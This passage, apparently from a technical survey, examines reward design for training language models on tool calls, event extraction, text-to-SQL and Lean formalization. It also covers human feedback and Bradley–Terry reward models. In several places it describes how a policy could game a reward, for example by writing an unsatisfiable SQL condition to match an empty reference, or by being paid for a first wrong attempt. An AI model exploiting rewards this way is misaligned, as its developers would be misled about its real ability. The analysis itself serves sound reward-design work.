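The benefit of training on ToolRL's reward also depends on the model. On BFCL, a 7B Qwen model scored 41.97% before training, 58.38% after GRPO and 36.53% after supervised fine-tuning on the same 4,000 examples. The Llama model improved from 22.09% to about 44% with either method.

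### A case for all-or-nothing credit

In *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about partial credit. Their reward is 1 if the response has the right format and the tool name and all arguments match the reference, and 0 otherwise. They found this reward the most effective for a 7B Qwen model, which scored 80.38% on BFCL's live portion. According to Paper Notes' summary of the work, partial credit for format gave 79.64%, and adding credit for the function name lowered the score to 76.61%. Adding the function-name credit raised accuracy on the curated portion from 87.83% to 88.54%.

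The results may disagree partly because the studies gave credit for different things. Zhang and colleagues added credit for the function name but not for individual arguments, and credit for the name alone also helped little in MATCH. Tool-N1 also used far more data than ToolRL, almost 70,000 examples compared with 4,000. A policy needs partial credit less when it can already solve many of its prompts some of the time. When Feng and colleagues trained both methods on ToolRL's data and averaged five runs, the additive reward scored 56.96% on BFCL and the all-or-nothing reward 53.91%. Partial credit therefore looks most useful when examples are few or hard, as long as it also covers the arguments.

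### Giving each turn its own credit

Matching can also show which part of an output was wrong, but this information is lost when the program adds all the scores into one number. Qu and colleagues keep this information in longer tasks, where the model calls a tool, reads the result and calls another. They reward each turn for its own calls and give the final answer an F1 score for its overlap with the correct answer. A token's advantage is the sum of a comparison of the whole interaction with others in the group and a comparison of the rewards from the token's turn onwards.

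An 8B Qwen model scored 36.86 with only the first of these numbers and 39.28 with both, using the same rewards, on a test set from the same source as its training data. Across three benchmarks it averaged 39.92, compared with 34.92 when only the final answer counted and 35.36 when ToolRL's score was applied to the whole interaction. It also made fewer calls than the untrained model (1,373 instead of 1,593), and a larger share of them succeeded (27.90% instead of 19.08%).

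They also tried a soft assignment, which lets several calls share the credit for one reference call, but it averaged 38.54, below the one-to-one version. They attribute the lower score to soft matching rewarding near misses, such as a call with one wrong parameter, even though these fail completely when executed.

### Event extraction with six rewards

An event has parts that depend on one another. In "The patient developed severe hearing loss after azithromycin", the trigger is "developed", the event type is an adverse event, and the arguments are "severe hearing loss" (role: effect) and "azithromycin" (role: drug). A model can find the right words but give them the wrong roles or attach them to the wrong event.

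Adjali, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *EAGER*, trained a 7B model to write events as Python objects, using six rewards:

| Reward | How the program computes it | Error it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 1 if the output parses, otherwise 0 | Malformed output |
| Extraction accuracy | Six F1 scores, for finding and labelling triggers and arguments and for attaching arguments to the right trigger | Wrong or missing content |
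| Groundedness | Share of predicted triggers and arguments that occur word for word in the source | Invented text |
| Over-generation | 1 minus the number of surplus events and arguments, divided by the number in the reference, but never below 0 | Too many predictions |
| Coverage | Number of predicted events and arguments relative to the reference, capped at 1 | Too few predictions |
| Span precision | Word overlap with the closest reference argument, minus a penalty for surplus words | Arguments that run too long |

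Only extraction accuracy and span precision compare the output's content with the reference. Coverage and over-generation compare counts, so a model that copies the right number of wrong words from the source gets the maximum score on four of the six rewards.

As the paper's appendix describes it, span precision would score a slightly long phrase above the exact one, because the reward is zero when no argument runs too long. If a model predicts "severe hearing loss after", which has one surplus word, it earns an overlap of 3/4 minus a penalty of 1/3, or 0.42. The reward for extraction accuracy has to offset this difference.

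Training combined seven datasets. It used a variant of GRPO that skips uniform groups, and a method that varies the prompts within a group. The table gives the average of the six F1 scores, in percent. The two-reward version uses only validity and extraction accuracy.

| Dataset | Subject | Untrained | Two rewards | Six rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiEvents | News | 13.65 | 20.12 | 21.31 |
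| PHEE | Drug side effects | 30.44 | 53.66 | 60.36 |
| CASIE | Cybersecurity | 7.47 | 15.70 | 14.66 |
| GENIA 2011 | Biomedicine | 12.58 | 26.11 | 26.32 |
| GENIA 2013 | Biomedicine | 9.69 | 24.10 | 23.39 |
| MLEE | Biomedicine | 8.49 | 21.62 | 23.42 |
| M2E2 | News | 32.14 | 30.22 | 46.09 |
| Average | | 16.35 | 27.36 | 30.79 |

Most of the improvement over the untrained model came with the first two rewards. The other four added 3.4 points on average, and about two-thirds of that gain came from the M2E2 dataset. At most 1,105 of M2E2's 6,013 passages contain an event, so a model that always reports an event makes many errors there. The over-generation reward alone raised the M2E2 score from 30.22 to 39.20.

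Adding any one of the four rewards to the first two raised the average, by 1.1 points for coverage and 1.6 for span precision. But when every output in a group had the same prompt, training with all six rewards averaged 22.54, lower than the 23.56 with only the first two. The extra rewards helped only when prompts varied within a group, so they may not help in ordinary GRPO.

Compared with the two-reward version, each added reward reduced extra arguments by 2,086 to 3,917 but increased missing arguments. Groundedness increased them the most, by 2,422. It averages over only the arguments that the model predicts, so leaving out a doubtful argument is safer than including it. Using all six rewards together limited the increase in missing arguments to 956.

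The comparisons with other methods are less reliable. Adjali and colleagues report that EAGER beats the best earlier method by 5.15 points. Their main table lists an average of 23.54 for EventRL, a method that rewards F1, but the detailed scores in their appendix average about 27.4 for EventRL and 30.0 for EAGER, which would cut the lead to under three points.

Supervised fine-tuning raised the 7B model's average score only from 16.35 to 16.51. On six of the seven datasets, a 13B model scored exactly the same before and after fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning probably barely changed the models. The results therefore don't show that reinforcement learning teaches models to extract events better than well-tuned supervised training does.

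### When the reference is wrong or too narrow

A field-matching reward treats every part of the reference as correct. Suppose an annotator misread the café's receipt and recorded the total as 49.80. If three outputs in a group have the true total of 4.98 and one has 49.80, an all-or-nothing reward gives the wrong output an advantage of 1.73 and each correct output an advantage of −0.58.

Zhang and colleagues removed examples whose reference didn't parse or called a tool missing from the list of available tools. This cut one source of single-turn examples from 10,500 to 8,183. Such a filter can't detect a wrong number in a valid field. A developer could also have a person check the prompts on which the policy's outputs agree with one another but not with the reference.

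An exact comparison can also mark equivalent values as different, such as the dates "2 March 2026" and "2026-03-02" or the vendors "Corner Café" and "Corner Cafe". Parsing both the output and the reference removes some of these differences. For example, Tool-N1's reward ignores the order of arguments, and Liu and colleagues convert arguments to a standard form before comparing them. The best rule depends on the field. Dates and numbers need to be converted and then compared exactly, while a free-text description may need a similarity score. Applying a similarity score to every field would bring back partial credit for 49.80.

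Sometimes an output differs from the reference only because it doesn't follow the annotators' habits. In the EAGER experiments, GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 on PHEE with a few examples in its prompt, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 18.86. The larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at recognizing drug side effects. It may have marked different words as triggers or written the events in a different form. A reward based on the same comparison would train a policy to follow the annotators' conventions, which is useful only if the program that reads the output depends on them.

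Converting values does not help when two outputs reach the same result in different ways. Qu and colleagues note that many search queries can serve one question equally well, and they name open-ended research as a task where reference calls are hard to define. Database queries have the same problem. A comparison of `SELECT` and `WHERE` clauses can be adjusted to ignore the short table name in the second café query, but it would still reject a query that filters the receipts in a subquery and then adds them up, even though that query returns the same total.

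## Running the output and rewarding the result

Two SQL queries can differ in nearly every word and still return the same rows, so an execution reward scores what a query returns and ignores its wording. Execution rewards work for any structured output that a computer can run, but the best-studied case is text-to-SQL, turning a question into a database query. In *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) date reinforcement learning with execution-based rewards to 2025 and report that it now underlies many of the strongest systems on public leaderboards.

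A program computes the reward in four steps:

1. It extracts the query from the response, usually from between agreed tags.
2. It runs the query on the database, with read-only access and a time limit.
3. It runs the reference query on the same database, or looks up a result it stored earlier.
4. It compares the two result tables and gives 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

If q is the model's query, q* the reference, D the database and O the result of running a query, then

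$$R_{\text{exec}}(q) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } O(q, D) = O(q^*, D) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The café query that only gave its table a short name now earns full marks, and so does one that filters the receipts in a subquery.

Running queries takes time. *Text-to-SPARQL Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (Pfeifer, Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026) trained a small model to write SPARQL, a query language for graphs of facts. One pass through 7,000 questions took about 30 hours on two GPUs. Database calls took up most of that time, even though the program had stored the reference answers in advance.

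### A wrong query can return the right table

Suppose the database holds only one receipt from the Corner Cafe, for 4.98. The reference query adds up the café's receipts and returns 4.98. The faulty query uses `MAX` instead of `SUM`, so it returns the largest receipt, which is also 4.98, and earns the full reward. If the database also held a café receipt for 3.50, the reference query would return 8.48 and the faulty one 4.98, so the program would catch the error.

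Test-suite accuracy, a stricter measure, applies this idea by running each query on several versions of the database with different contents. *Progress-SQL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures on Spider, a benchmark with 200 databases. An untrained 7B Qwen model answered 79.7% of the development questions correctly on the original databases but only 73.8% on the whole suite, so about 7% of its apparently correct queries gave the right result only because of what the original databases happened to contain. SQL-R1, a model trained with a reward for correct results, fell from 81.8% to 67.6% in the paper's reproduction.

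Training on one database per question doesn't always widen this gap. In *ReEx-SQL*, Dai, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured a gap of 6.3 points for a 7B Qwen model that reasoned before answering, and 2.2 points after GRPO. But their reward also compared the query with the reference, which may have discouraged queries that return the right result by chance. A developer who has several versions of a database could run each query on all of them during training, though this takes more executions.

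### Comparing the tables more strictly

The comparison can go wrong even when the database is rich enough. Suppose the question asks which vendors appear in the receipts, and the reference uses `DISTINCT` to list each vendor once. A model that leaves out `DISTINCT` lists the Corner Cafe once for every visit. The usual measure, execution accuracy, turns each result into a set before comparing, so it ignores repeats and row order and treats the two results as equal. But it rejects a correct result whose columns are in a different order.

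*DualSQL* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2026) proposes robust execution match to fix these faults. The method keeps duplicate rows and looks for a column order that makes the two tables identical. If the reference query contains `ORDER BY`, the rows must also be in the same order. Otherwise, the method sorts both tables first.

They trained the same 8B Qwen model with each comparison as the reward and tested it on BIRD's development questions. The table gives accuracy in percent:

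| Comparison used as reward | Execution accuracy | Robust execution match |
|---|---|---|
| Execution accuracy | 69.2 | 63.7 |
| Robust execution match | 69.6 | 66.7 |

The stricter reward raised the score on the stricter measure by 3.0 points. Its lead of 0.4 on the ordinary measure is too small to count as an improvement, since repeated tests of the same trained model varied by about 0.3, but it does show that the stricter reward did not lower performance on that measure. The errors also fit the explanation, since the model trained on execution accuracy had trouble with questions that needed `DISTINCT` or `ORDER BY`, the cases its reward couldn't distinguish.

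Robust execution match is stricter about rows but more lenient about columns. The 4B version of DualSQL scored 85.3% on Spider under this measure and 81.9% under execution accuracy, presumably because many correct results had their columns in another order. But if the question asks for tax and then total, a query that returns total and then tax will also pass, and software that reads columns by position will confuse the two. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is still a proxy for equivalence and can give false signals.

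### When the reference query is wrong

All these comparisons assume that the reference query answers the question, but a noticeable share of the reference queries in BIRD don't. For *Think2SQL*, Papicchio, Cagliero and colleagues (2025) removed 421 of the 9,428 training examples because the query was faulty or the example was a duplicate.

Chen and colleagues started from an officially revised version of the training set and still found many errors. They set aside 466 questions on which Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 32 attempts, both when it answered directly and when it could explore the database. They inspected these by hand and corrected 384 annotation errors. If each error was in a different question, the reference was wrong in about four out of five of these questions. Looking for questions that a strong model repeatedly fails is therefore an easy way to find suspect references, although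 it will miss any mistake that the model shares with the annotator.

A faulty reference query is especially harmful when it returns no rows. If an annotator wrote `vendor = 'Corner Caffe'` and the result is empty, any other query with an empty result matches it, so a policy could earn the reward by writing a condition that no row satisfies. Tian, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Aware NL2SQL*, guard against this by discarding reference queries with empty results. They also have a model write each reference three times and keep it only if all three versions agree.

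### The dispute over partial credit

The opposite error is to give a nearly correct query no credit. *Reward Blindness* (Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a query about female students that joins the right tables but filters on 'Female' where the database contains 'F'. It returns the wrong count and scores 0, the same as a query unrelated to the question. If every query in a GRPO group scores 0, the policy learns nothing from that question.

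Three systems from 2025 represent the main positions on what to do about this:

- **Arctic-Text2SQL-R1**, from Snowflake, rewards only a matching result. According to Nair and colleagues, its developers avoided additional terms because they associated them with unstable training.
- **Reasoning-SQL** adds partial credit for using the right tables and columns, for sharing n-grams with the reference, for valid syntax and for the opinion of a model judge.
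- **Graph-Reward-SQL** doesn't execute the query. It parses the query and the reference into trees of clauses, compares them as graphs, and also scores the intermediate steps of long queries. This avoids the cost of running the query but still requires a reference.

Partial credit can favour the wrong query. The café's incorrect `MAX` query is closer to the reference than the correct query with the short table name, whether similarity is measured by single words or by word pairs (for pairs, a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 compared with 0.2). A composite reward ranks the two queries correctly only if the weight on the result is large enough to outweigh this difference. A purely structural comparison has no result term to correct the ranking.

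Published scores seem to favour the simple reward, but the systems being compared differ in much more than the reward. On BIRD's development set, the 7B version of Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 scores 68.9%, compared with 64.0% for Reasoning-SQL and 63.0% for Graph-Reward-SQL. The starting model also affects the score. *SQL-R1* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) reports 66.6% for a 7B model trained from OmniSQL, a fine-tuned model that already scored 66.1%. The same method reached 63.1% from an ordinary Qwen model, and Zhang and colleagues got 59.8% when they reproduced it.

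Four of the papers report different baseline scores for the same untrained 7B Qwen coding model on BIRD: 47.6% in *Think2SQL*, 48.7% in *ReEx-SQL*, 52.3% in *Progress-SQL* and 58.2% in *SQL-R1*. They use different prompts and numbers of attempts per question. This spread of over ten points is larger than any difference between the three rewards, so only comparisons within one experiment can settle the dispute.

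### Tests with the same model and data

In the most direct test, Papicchio and colleagues trained Qwen models on about 9,000 BIRD questions, once with an all-or-nothing execution reward and once with a graded one. The graded reward is the average of three numbers: the share of the output that belongs in the correct result, the share of the correct result that the output contains, and the ratio between the two row counts. In their example, a query that returns one unnecessary column and too many rows scores 0.5, 1 and 0.4, for a reward of 0.63. Both versions also include the same small terms for format.

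The results on BIRD's development set, in percent, were:

| Starting model | All or nothing | Graded | Hardest questions, all or nothing | Hardest questions, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 48.5 | 50.0 | 27.3 | 33.6 |
| 7B | 55.2 | 56.1 | 40.6 | 38.5 |
| 3B, after supervised fine-tuning | 48.2 | 48.2 | 34.3 | 30.5 |
| 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 51.6 | 53.7 | 34.3 | 42.7 |

The graded reward won three of the four overall comparisons and tied the other. The paper calls partial scores "crucial", which is too strong for gains of 0.9 to 2.1 points from single training runs. On the hardest questions, where partial credit ought to help most, each reward won two of the four comparisons. There are only 143 such questions, so a two-point difference is about three answers.

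Overlap between results also helps less when the answer is a single number. The `MAX` query returns the wrong value but the right number of rows, so it scores a third. `SELECT 7` scores the same, even though it doesn't read any table.

Pfeifer and colleagues tested partial credit for resembling the reference query. Their basic reward combined the F1 score of the returned answers with terms for format, length and use of the required entities. A second version added the BLEU score between the query and the reference, and a term for similar length. With these additions, the share of queries that ran rose from 83% to 85%, but the share with exactly the right answer fell from 47% to 44%. The new terms also cut the portion of the maximum reward that depended on results from 55% to 35%, so the loss may come from this dilution as well as from the faults of BLEU. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference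 queries beat both versions, with exactly the right answer for 69% of queries.

Two other papers removed one term of a composite reward at a time. The table gives accuracy on BIRD in percent for a 7B Qwen model:

| Term removed | SQL-R1 | ReEx-SQL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| Correct result | 62.4 | – |
| Query runs | 60.7 | – |
| Query runs and result is correct | – | 54.4 |
| Format | 60.4 | – |
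| Length | 61.0 | – |
| Exact copy of the reference query | – | 58.0 |
| Right tables and columns | – | 57.8 |
| Exploring the database | – | 59.2 |

The two columns appear to contradict each other. The execution term matters most in *ReEx-SQL*, while the reward for a correct result matters least in *SQL-R1*. Much of this difference comes from the formulas. SQL-R1's length reward is zero unless the result is correct, so it still rewards correctness when the result reward is removed. Suppose all four queries in a group run and one is correct. The correct query scores about 7 points more than the others with the result reward and about 1 point more without it. GRPO removes that difference in scale, so the advantages are the same either way. The ablation therefore provides little evidence about the value of rewarding correct results.

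In *ReEx-SQL*, removing the execution term takes away most of the signal for correctness. The drops in accuracy from removing the other terms are harder to interpret, because changing only the weights of the five terms moved accuracy between 60.9% and 63.4%. That range is about as wide as most of the drops from removing a single term.

### Rewarding improvement over several attempts

Zhang and colleagues give partial credit for improving a query over several attempts. During training, their model has up to four attempts at each query. After each failure, a program compares the query's clauses with those of the reference query and reports errors such as a missing join. Part of the reward depends on how much closer the last attempt is to the reference than the first. Closeness is the average of a clause comparison score and word-pair overlap. Another part of the reward is 2.0 for a correct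 result on the first attempt, halved for every extra attempt.

Accuracy on BIRD was 64.3% with the full reward, 61.6% without the clause comparison, and 62.1% without the word pairs. A version with a single attempt and no reward for improvement reached 61.2%. These results support partial credit, but only in a setting where the model also sees feedback derived from the reference.

Removing the halving reduced accuracy to 47.5%, below the untrained model's 52.3%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the model came to depend on the feedback, which isn't available in the test. Judging by the published reward weights, a more direct cause may be that, without the halving, the policy earns more for starting with a mistake. A query that is right first time can't improve, so it incurs the 0.25 penalty for no progress and earns 2.75. Without the halving, a query that runs but is wrong at first, then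 succeeds after moving closer to the reference, earns 3.0 plus the size of the improvement. With the halving, a correct second attempt earns more than a correct first one only if the similarity rises by over 0.75, which requires a very poor start.

### Errors that leave the result unchanged

Partial credit deals with queries that return the wrong result. Nair and colleagues study faults in queries that return the right one, such as an unnecessary join that makes the query slower and more likely to break when the database changes. They define reward error sensitivity, which measures how well a reward R separates outputs with an error of type e from outputs without it:

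$$\text{RES}(R, e) = \left|\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid e \text{ present}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid e \text{ absent}] \,\right|$$

If queries with an unnecessary join receive an average reward of 0.51 and the others receive 0.73, the sensitivity is 0.22. If both groups average 0.73, the sensitivity is zero.

They prove that when the sensitivity is zero and the baseline is the average reward, queries with the error and queries without it both have an average advantage of zero. Zero sensitivity means that both groups have the same average reward, which is therefore also the overall average. Subtracting this baseline leaves an average of zero in each group, so no component of the update systematically targets the error.

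The error can still become rarer or more common without contradicting the theorem, because individual queries within each group still have positive and negative advantages, and the resulting updates can affect the error indirectly. For example, if the policy adds unnecessary joins mainly in long queries, and training shortens its queries for some other reason, the joins will become rarer. If the policy instead tends to add them in a style of query that otherwise works well, training may make them more common.

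This also limits the paper's corollary that an execution reward has zero sensitivity to every error that leaves the result unchanged. The join doesn't affect the reward, but queries with the join may contain more of the other mistakes. In that case their average reward is lower and the sensitivity isn't zero.

A second result is that, when the learning rate is small and an error is independent of everything else the reward measures, the expected fall in the error's frequency is roughly proportional to the sensitivity and to the number of updates. At zero sensitivity, the frequency changes only through random drift.

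Nair and colleagues checked this with a simulated policy that consists of two probabilities, a 30% chance of an error in a filter condition and a 20% chance of a join error. A filter error changes the result in 90% of cases. In one version, a join error changes the result in 30% of cases, giving sensitivities of about 0.22 for join errors and 0.85 for filter errors. In another version, join errors never change the result.

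The policy was trained with GRPO on 16 groups of eight outputs per step. When join errors never changed the result, their rate was still 0.20 after 2,000 steps, while the rate of filter errors had fallen to 0.004. When some join errors did change the result, the join error rate fell to 0.054 after 500 steps. It fell to 0.021 with a reward that gave half its weight to the result and a quarter to each of two detectors, one for join errors and one for filter errors. With detectors that wrongly flagged 20% of error-free queries and missed 10% of errors, the rate was 0.033.

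The simulation confirms the arithmetic but provides little evidence about real models. It makes the two errors independent, which rules out the indirect effects that the theorem allows. Nair and colleagues trained no language model. Their real data comes from four systems that rely on prompting and gives the theory little support. They compared the weakest system with the strongest to test whether errors with higher sensitivity had declined more. The rankings by sensitivity and by decline agreed closely for four types of error, but including a fifth, incorrect use of `GROUP BY`, removed the correlation. That error had an estimated sensitivity of only 0.08 but still fell by 97.6%, probably because the stronger system rarely uses the clause.

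Developers could add automatic checks to the execution reward. Nine existing detectors need only the database, take about 30 milliseconds per query and find 45–60% of the errors in the four systems. But the detectors can be wrong. Up to 54% of the queries flagged for unnecessary joins returned the correct result. Some of those queries do contain a wasteful join, but others are probably fine.

To limit the damage, Nair and colleagues give the result at least half of the total weight. A query with the right result then scores at least 0.5, even if every detector raises a false alarm, and a query with the wrong result scores at most 0.5. The checks can therefore produce a tie but never rank a wrong result above a right one. This protects every query that matches the reference result, including one that matches by luck.

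Better test data can expose some of the errors that an execution reward misses. For example, an unnecessary join with a table of courses doesn't change a count of students if each student takes one course, but it counts a student twice if she takes two. Running the query on a second database that includes such a student can therefore let the execution reward penalise the error. This won't help if the join only makes the query slower.

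### Training from answers alone

An execution reward requires the correct result, but not a reference query. In *Reinforcing Code Generation*, Kulkarni and Srikumar (2025) trained models on about 3,000 questions about athletes and their medals, using the answers but no reference queries. They explicitly assume that the code is correct if its answer is correct. The reward is −100 if the query fails to run. If it runs, the reward is 1, plus up to 100 for overlap with the correct answer and another 1,000 if the answer is exactly right.

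The accuracy of SQLCoder, a 7B model, rose from 31.5% to 49.8%, close to the 70B version's 52.1%. Another model, CodeGemma, wrote fewer invalid queries but didn't become more accurate. Kulkarni and Srikumar also tested SQLCoder on databases with altered facts, such as different years or medals. Its accuracy there rose from 29.2% to 47.1%, so the model had mostly learned queries that still work when the data changes.

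Training used only two outputs per question, so the advantages were 1 and −1 whenever the rewards differed, whether by 1 point or 1,000. The reward therefore served only to rank the two queries, and partial credit broke ties between two wrong answers.

Some questions have no correct query. "Top customers" may refer to revenue or number of orders, and the database may lack the necessary column. If every training question has a reference query, an execution reward teaches the model to always write a query. Tian and colleagues therefore include ambiguous and unanswerable questions, for which the right output is a request for clarification or a refusal. For answerable questions, their reward combines the structure of the query with the overlap between its results and the reference results. For the others, it uses embeddings to compare the response's meaning with that of a reference response,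 and it penalises any invented SQL. Their model averaged 91.5% on a benchmark built with the same method as the training data, so its accuracy on questions from elsewhere could be lower.

### A contrast from formal mathematics

In formal mathematics, a model may have to translate a theorem from ordinary language into Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Lean first checks the types, which confirms that the statement is well formed. Like checking that a SQL query runs, this doesn't show that the output matches what the user asked for.

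Take the theorem that for every natural number there is a larger prime. Here are a correct translation and a faulty one:

- `∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p`
- `∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n < p → Nat.Prime p`

Both pass the type check, so a reward for passing it can't separate the two. The second means only that some number p is prime if it is larger than n, which is true for p = 0 because 0 is never larger than n. A reward for statements that a prover can prove would favour this faulty one, since it is much easier to prove.

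Formal theorem statements don't produce a result table to compare. A reward for equivalence of meaning can instead be based on whether an automatic prover can derive the model's statement and a reference statement from each other. The prover has to be restricted to simple steps, because a strong one could prove each statement without using the other, and any two true theorems would then count as equivalent.

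## Learning from human ratings and corrections

A person can judge an output that has no reference and no result to compare it with. The accountant who asked about the café knows whether the question meant only this year's receipts, even if nobody wrote that down. Human feedback can therefore cover parts of the task specification that no program checks. But people are slow and overlook mistakes, and the value of their judgments depends on what a developer asks them for:

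- A rating places one output on a scale, for example from one to five.
- A choice picks the better of two outputs for the same prompt.
- A mark labels one part of an output as right or wrong.
- A correction replaces the wrong part or the whole output.

Corrections are the most informative kind of feedback because a corrected output can serve as a reference, but they take the most time and skill. Sokolov and colleagues count choosing between two outputs as twice as much work as giving feedback on one, and they warn that users of a real system may not be willing to do it.

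### Why queries are hard to rate

Someone who can't read SQL can't tell that the café query with `MAX` is wrong and the one with `SUM` is right. Seeing the answer helps only if they know what it should be. *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback* (Lawrence and Riezler, 2018) gives the example of a question about the number of hotels in Paris. OpenStreetMap, a map database that volunteers maintain, listed 951, and few people would count that many to check an answer. A rating scale doesn't suit queries either, because a query is correct or it isn't, and a low score doesn't show which part the policy should change.

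According to *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (2022), even experts find it hard to pick the right database query by eye. In the paper's method, a program generates a small database on which the candidate queries return different results, and a person picks the correct result instead of the correct query. With café receipts of 4.98 and 3.50, the person would choose between the total, 8.48, and the larger receipt, 4.98.

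Because people make mistakes, the method lowers the probability of the other candidates instead of discarding them. Suppose the two café queries start out equally likely and people pick the right result 90% of the time. One vote for 8.48 raises the probability of the `SUM` query to 90%, and a second independent vote raises it to about 99%. Eleven people who weren't programmers labelled 240 questions from the Spider benchmark this way. The method can't find the right query if it isn't among the candidates.

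### Turning a query into statements

Lawrence and Riezler chose to describe the query itself in plain words. By their account, they were the first to significantly improve a system of this kind using a log of human feedback. The system translated English questions into queries on OpenStreetMap. They collected feedback in four steps:

1. The system writes one query for a question.
2. A program turns the query into short statements of up to eight types, such as the town, the kind of place, the distance and the compass direction.
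3. A user answers yes or no to each statement, with pop-up definitions of the map's terms.
4. A script maps each answer back to the tokens behind the statement and gives them 1 for yes or 0 for no.

For the question "how many towns north of Heidelberg", the system wrote a query that searched to the south. The form listed "Cardinal Direction: South", so a user could spot the error without reading the query.

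Let δ be the mark on a token, x the question, y the logged query and π the policy. The basic token-level objective, which training maximizes, is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{j} \delta_{t,j}\,\log \pi(y_{t,j} \mid y_{t,<j}, x_t)$$

With marks of 0 and 1, this is equivalent to supervised training on the system's own queries with the wrong tokens left out of the loss. If the accountant marked only `MAX` as wrong, the rest of the café query would still become more probable, whereas ordinary GRPO would give every token in the query the same advantage. However, this method doesn't directly make `MAX` less probable or supply the correct token, `SUM`.

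Nine users marked 995 queries, with one user per query. Each query took 16.4 seconds on average, for a total of about four and a half hours. Lawrence and Riezler also simulated marks for 22,765 queries by giving a token 1 if the reference query had the same token in the same position. This strict comparison needs the reference queries that human feedback was meant to replace. The table gives F1 scores for the answers to 2,000 test questions, averaged over three runs. The starting system was trained on 2,000 questions with reference queries.

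| Training | Human marks | Simulated marks |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 57.45 | 57.45 |
| Supervised, on fully correct queries only | 57.79 | 63.22 |
| One reward per query | 58.04 | 61.80 |
| One reward per query, reweighted | 58.01 | 62.91 |
| Token-level rewards | 58.11 | 63.85 |
| Token-level rewards, reweighted | 58.44 | 64.41 |

Reweighting keeps the policy from overfitting to the earlier system's outputs. The best method gained 0.99 points from human marks and 6.96 from simulated ones (the paper's text gives 7.45, which doesn't match its table). At 16.4 seconds per query, people would need about 104 hours to mark the larger set.

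The simulation supports token-level rewards more clearly than the human data does. With human marks, the best method significantly beat the baseline and supervised training, but Lawrence and Riezler don't report a significant lead over using one reward per query. Training on human marks also mostly corrected map labels, such as replacing `landuse: retail` with `shop: florist`. Label corrections accounted for 90% of the questions that the system newly got right, and changes to the structure of the query accounted for only 4%.

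Judging by the published forms, users could also overlook omissions. On each form, they marked whether the listed information appeared in the question. If a query left out "closest", the form would contain no statement about it, and a user could answer yes throughout. Users approved every statement for 53% of the queries, while 46% of the larger set matched the reference exactly. That gap may come partly from missed errors and partly from correct queries that differ from the reference.

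*Counterfactual Learning from Human Proofreading Feedback for Semantic Parsing* (2018), a follow-up by Lawrence and Riezler, proposes letting users make corrections as well, but does not test the idea. When a user rejects a statement, the system could show its next most probable query without that statement, or offer a menu of alternatives.

### Ratings against choices in translation

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) compared rating translations individually with choosing between two at a time. An earlier project had collected 148,000 star ratings of translated product titles from shoppers but learned little from them, possibly because the ratings were unreliable. Kreutzer and colleagues recruited university students fluent in German and English. Sixteen rated 800 translations from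 one to five, and 14 chose between the same translations, arranged in 400 pairs.

Raters agreed little with one another on either task. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for choices. Adjusting for each rater's tendency to score high or low raised the alpha for ratings to 0.28. When the same person saw an item twice, the average alpha was 0.40 for ratings and 0.51 for choices, but the difference between the two tasks could be due to chance.

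Next, they trained a reward estimator, a network that predicts how people would rate a translation, and used it to train the translation system. These are the BLEU scores on the test set:

| Reward | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 27.0 |
| Human ratings, used directly | 27.5 |
| Estimator trained on human choices | 27.8 |
| Estimator trained on human ratings | 28.1 |
| Estimator trained on simulated ratings | 28.2 |
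| Comparison with references, without limit | 32.5 |

The estimator let the system learn from new translations nobody had rated, which probably explains why it beat direct use of the ratings. Noise in the human ratings did little harm, since simulated ratings did only 0.1 better. Keeping only the eight most self-consistent raters raised agreement to 0.51 but left BLEU at 28.1, perhaps because averaging across raters had already removed much of the noise.

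Kreutzer and colleagues trained the estimator behind the 1.1 BLEU gain on 800 translations rated by people. To prevent overfitting, they also trained it on 90,000 other translations with automatic scores, and drew about 80% of its training batches from these. They report no results for an estimator trained on the automatic scores alone, so it is uncertain how much the human ratings contributed to the gain.

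### What has changed since 2018

Both experiments used small recurrent networks, so their gains are a poor guide to what feedback would add to a current language model. Reward models now usually start from a language model that can already read code and JSON, and the datasets are much larger. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains over 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 people. Of those comparisons, 8,857 concern code, but only about 460 concern SQL.

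Choices between responses have become more common than ratings, despite the result for translation. Wang and colleagues combine the two by asking which response is better and by how much. In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) first trained a reward model for tool calls to predict a score for each output. The model learned to imitate the spread of scores in its training data and did poorly on new tasks, so they switched to pairs of outputs. However, their scores came from a program rather than from people.

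### Fitting a reward model to choices

To turn choices into a reward, developers usually fit a Bradley–Terry model. They take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, r. The probability that a person prefers output y₊ to y₋ for prompt x is then

$$P(y_+ \succ y_- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_+)}}{e^{r(x,y_+)} + e^{r(x,y_-)}}$$

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If two outputs score 2 and 1, the probability of choosing the first is 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability, because only the difference matters. *ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a small penalty that keeps scores centred on zero.

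If 70% of people prefer one output to another, the best-fitting difference in reward is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This difference reflects how consistently people choose, not how harmful an error is. A missing comment that everyone notices can therefore lower the reward more than a wrong join that few people notice.

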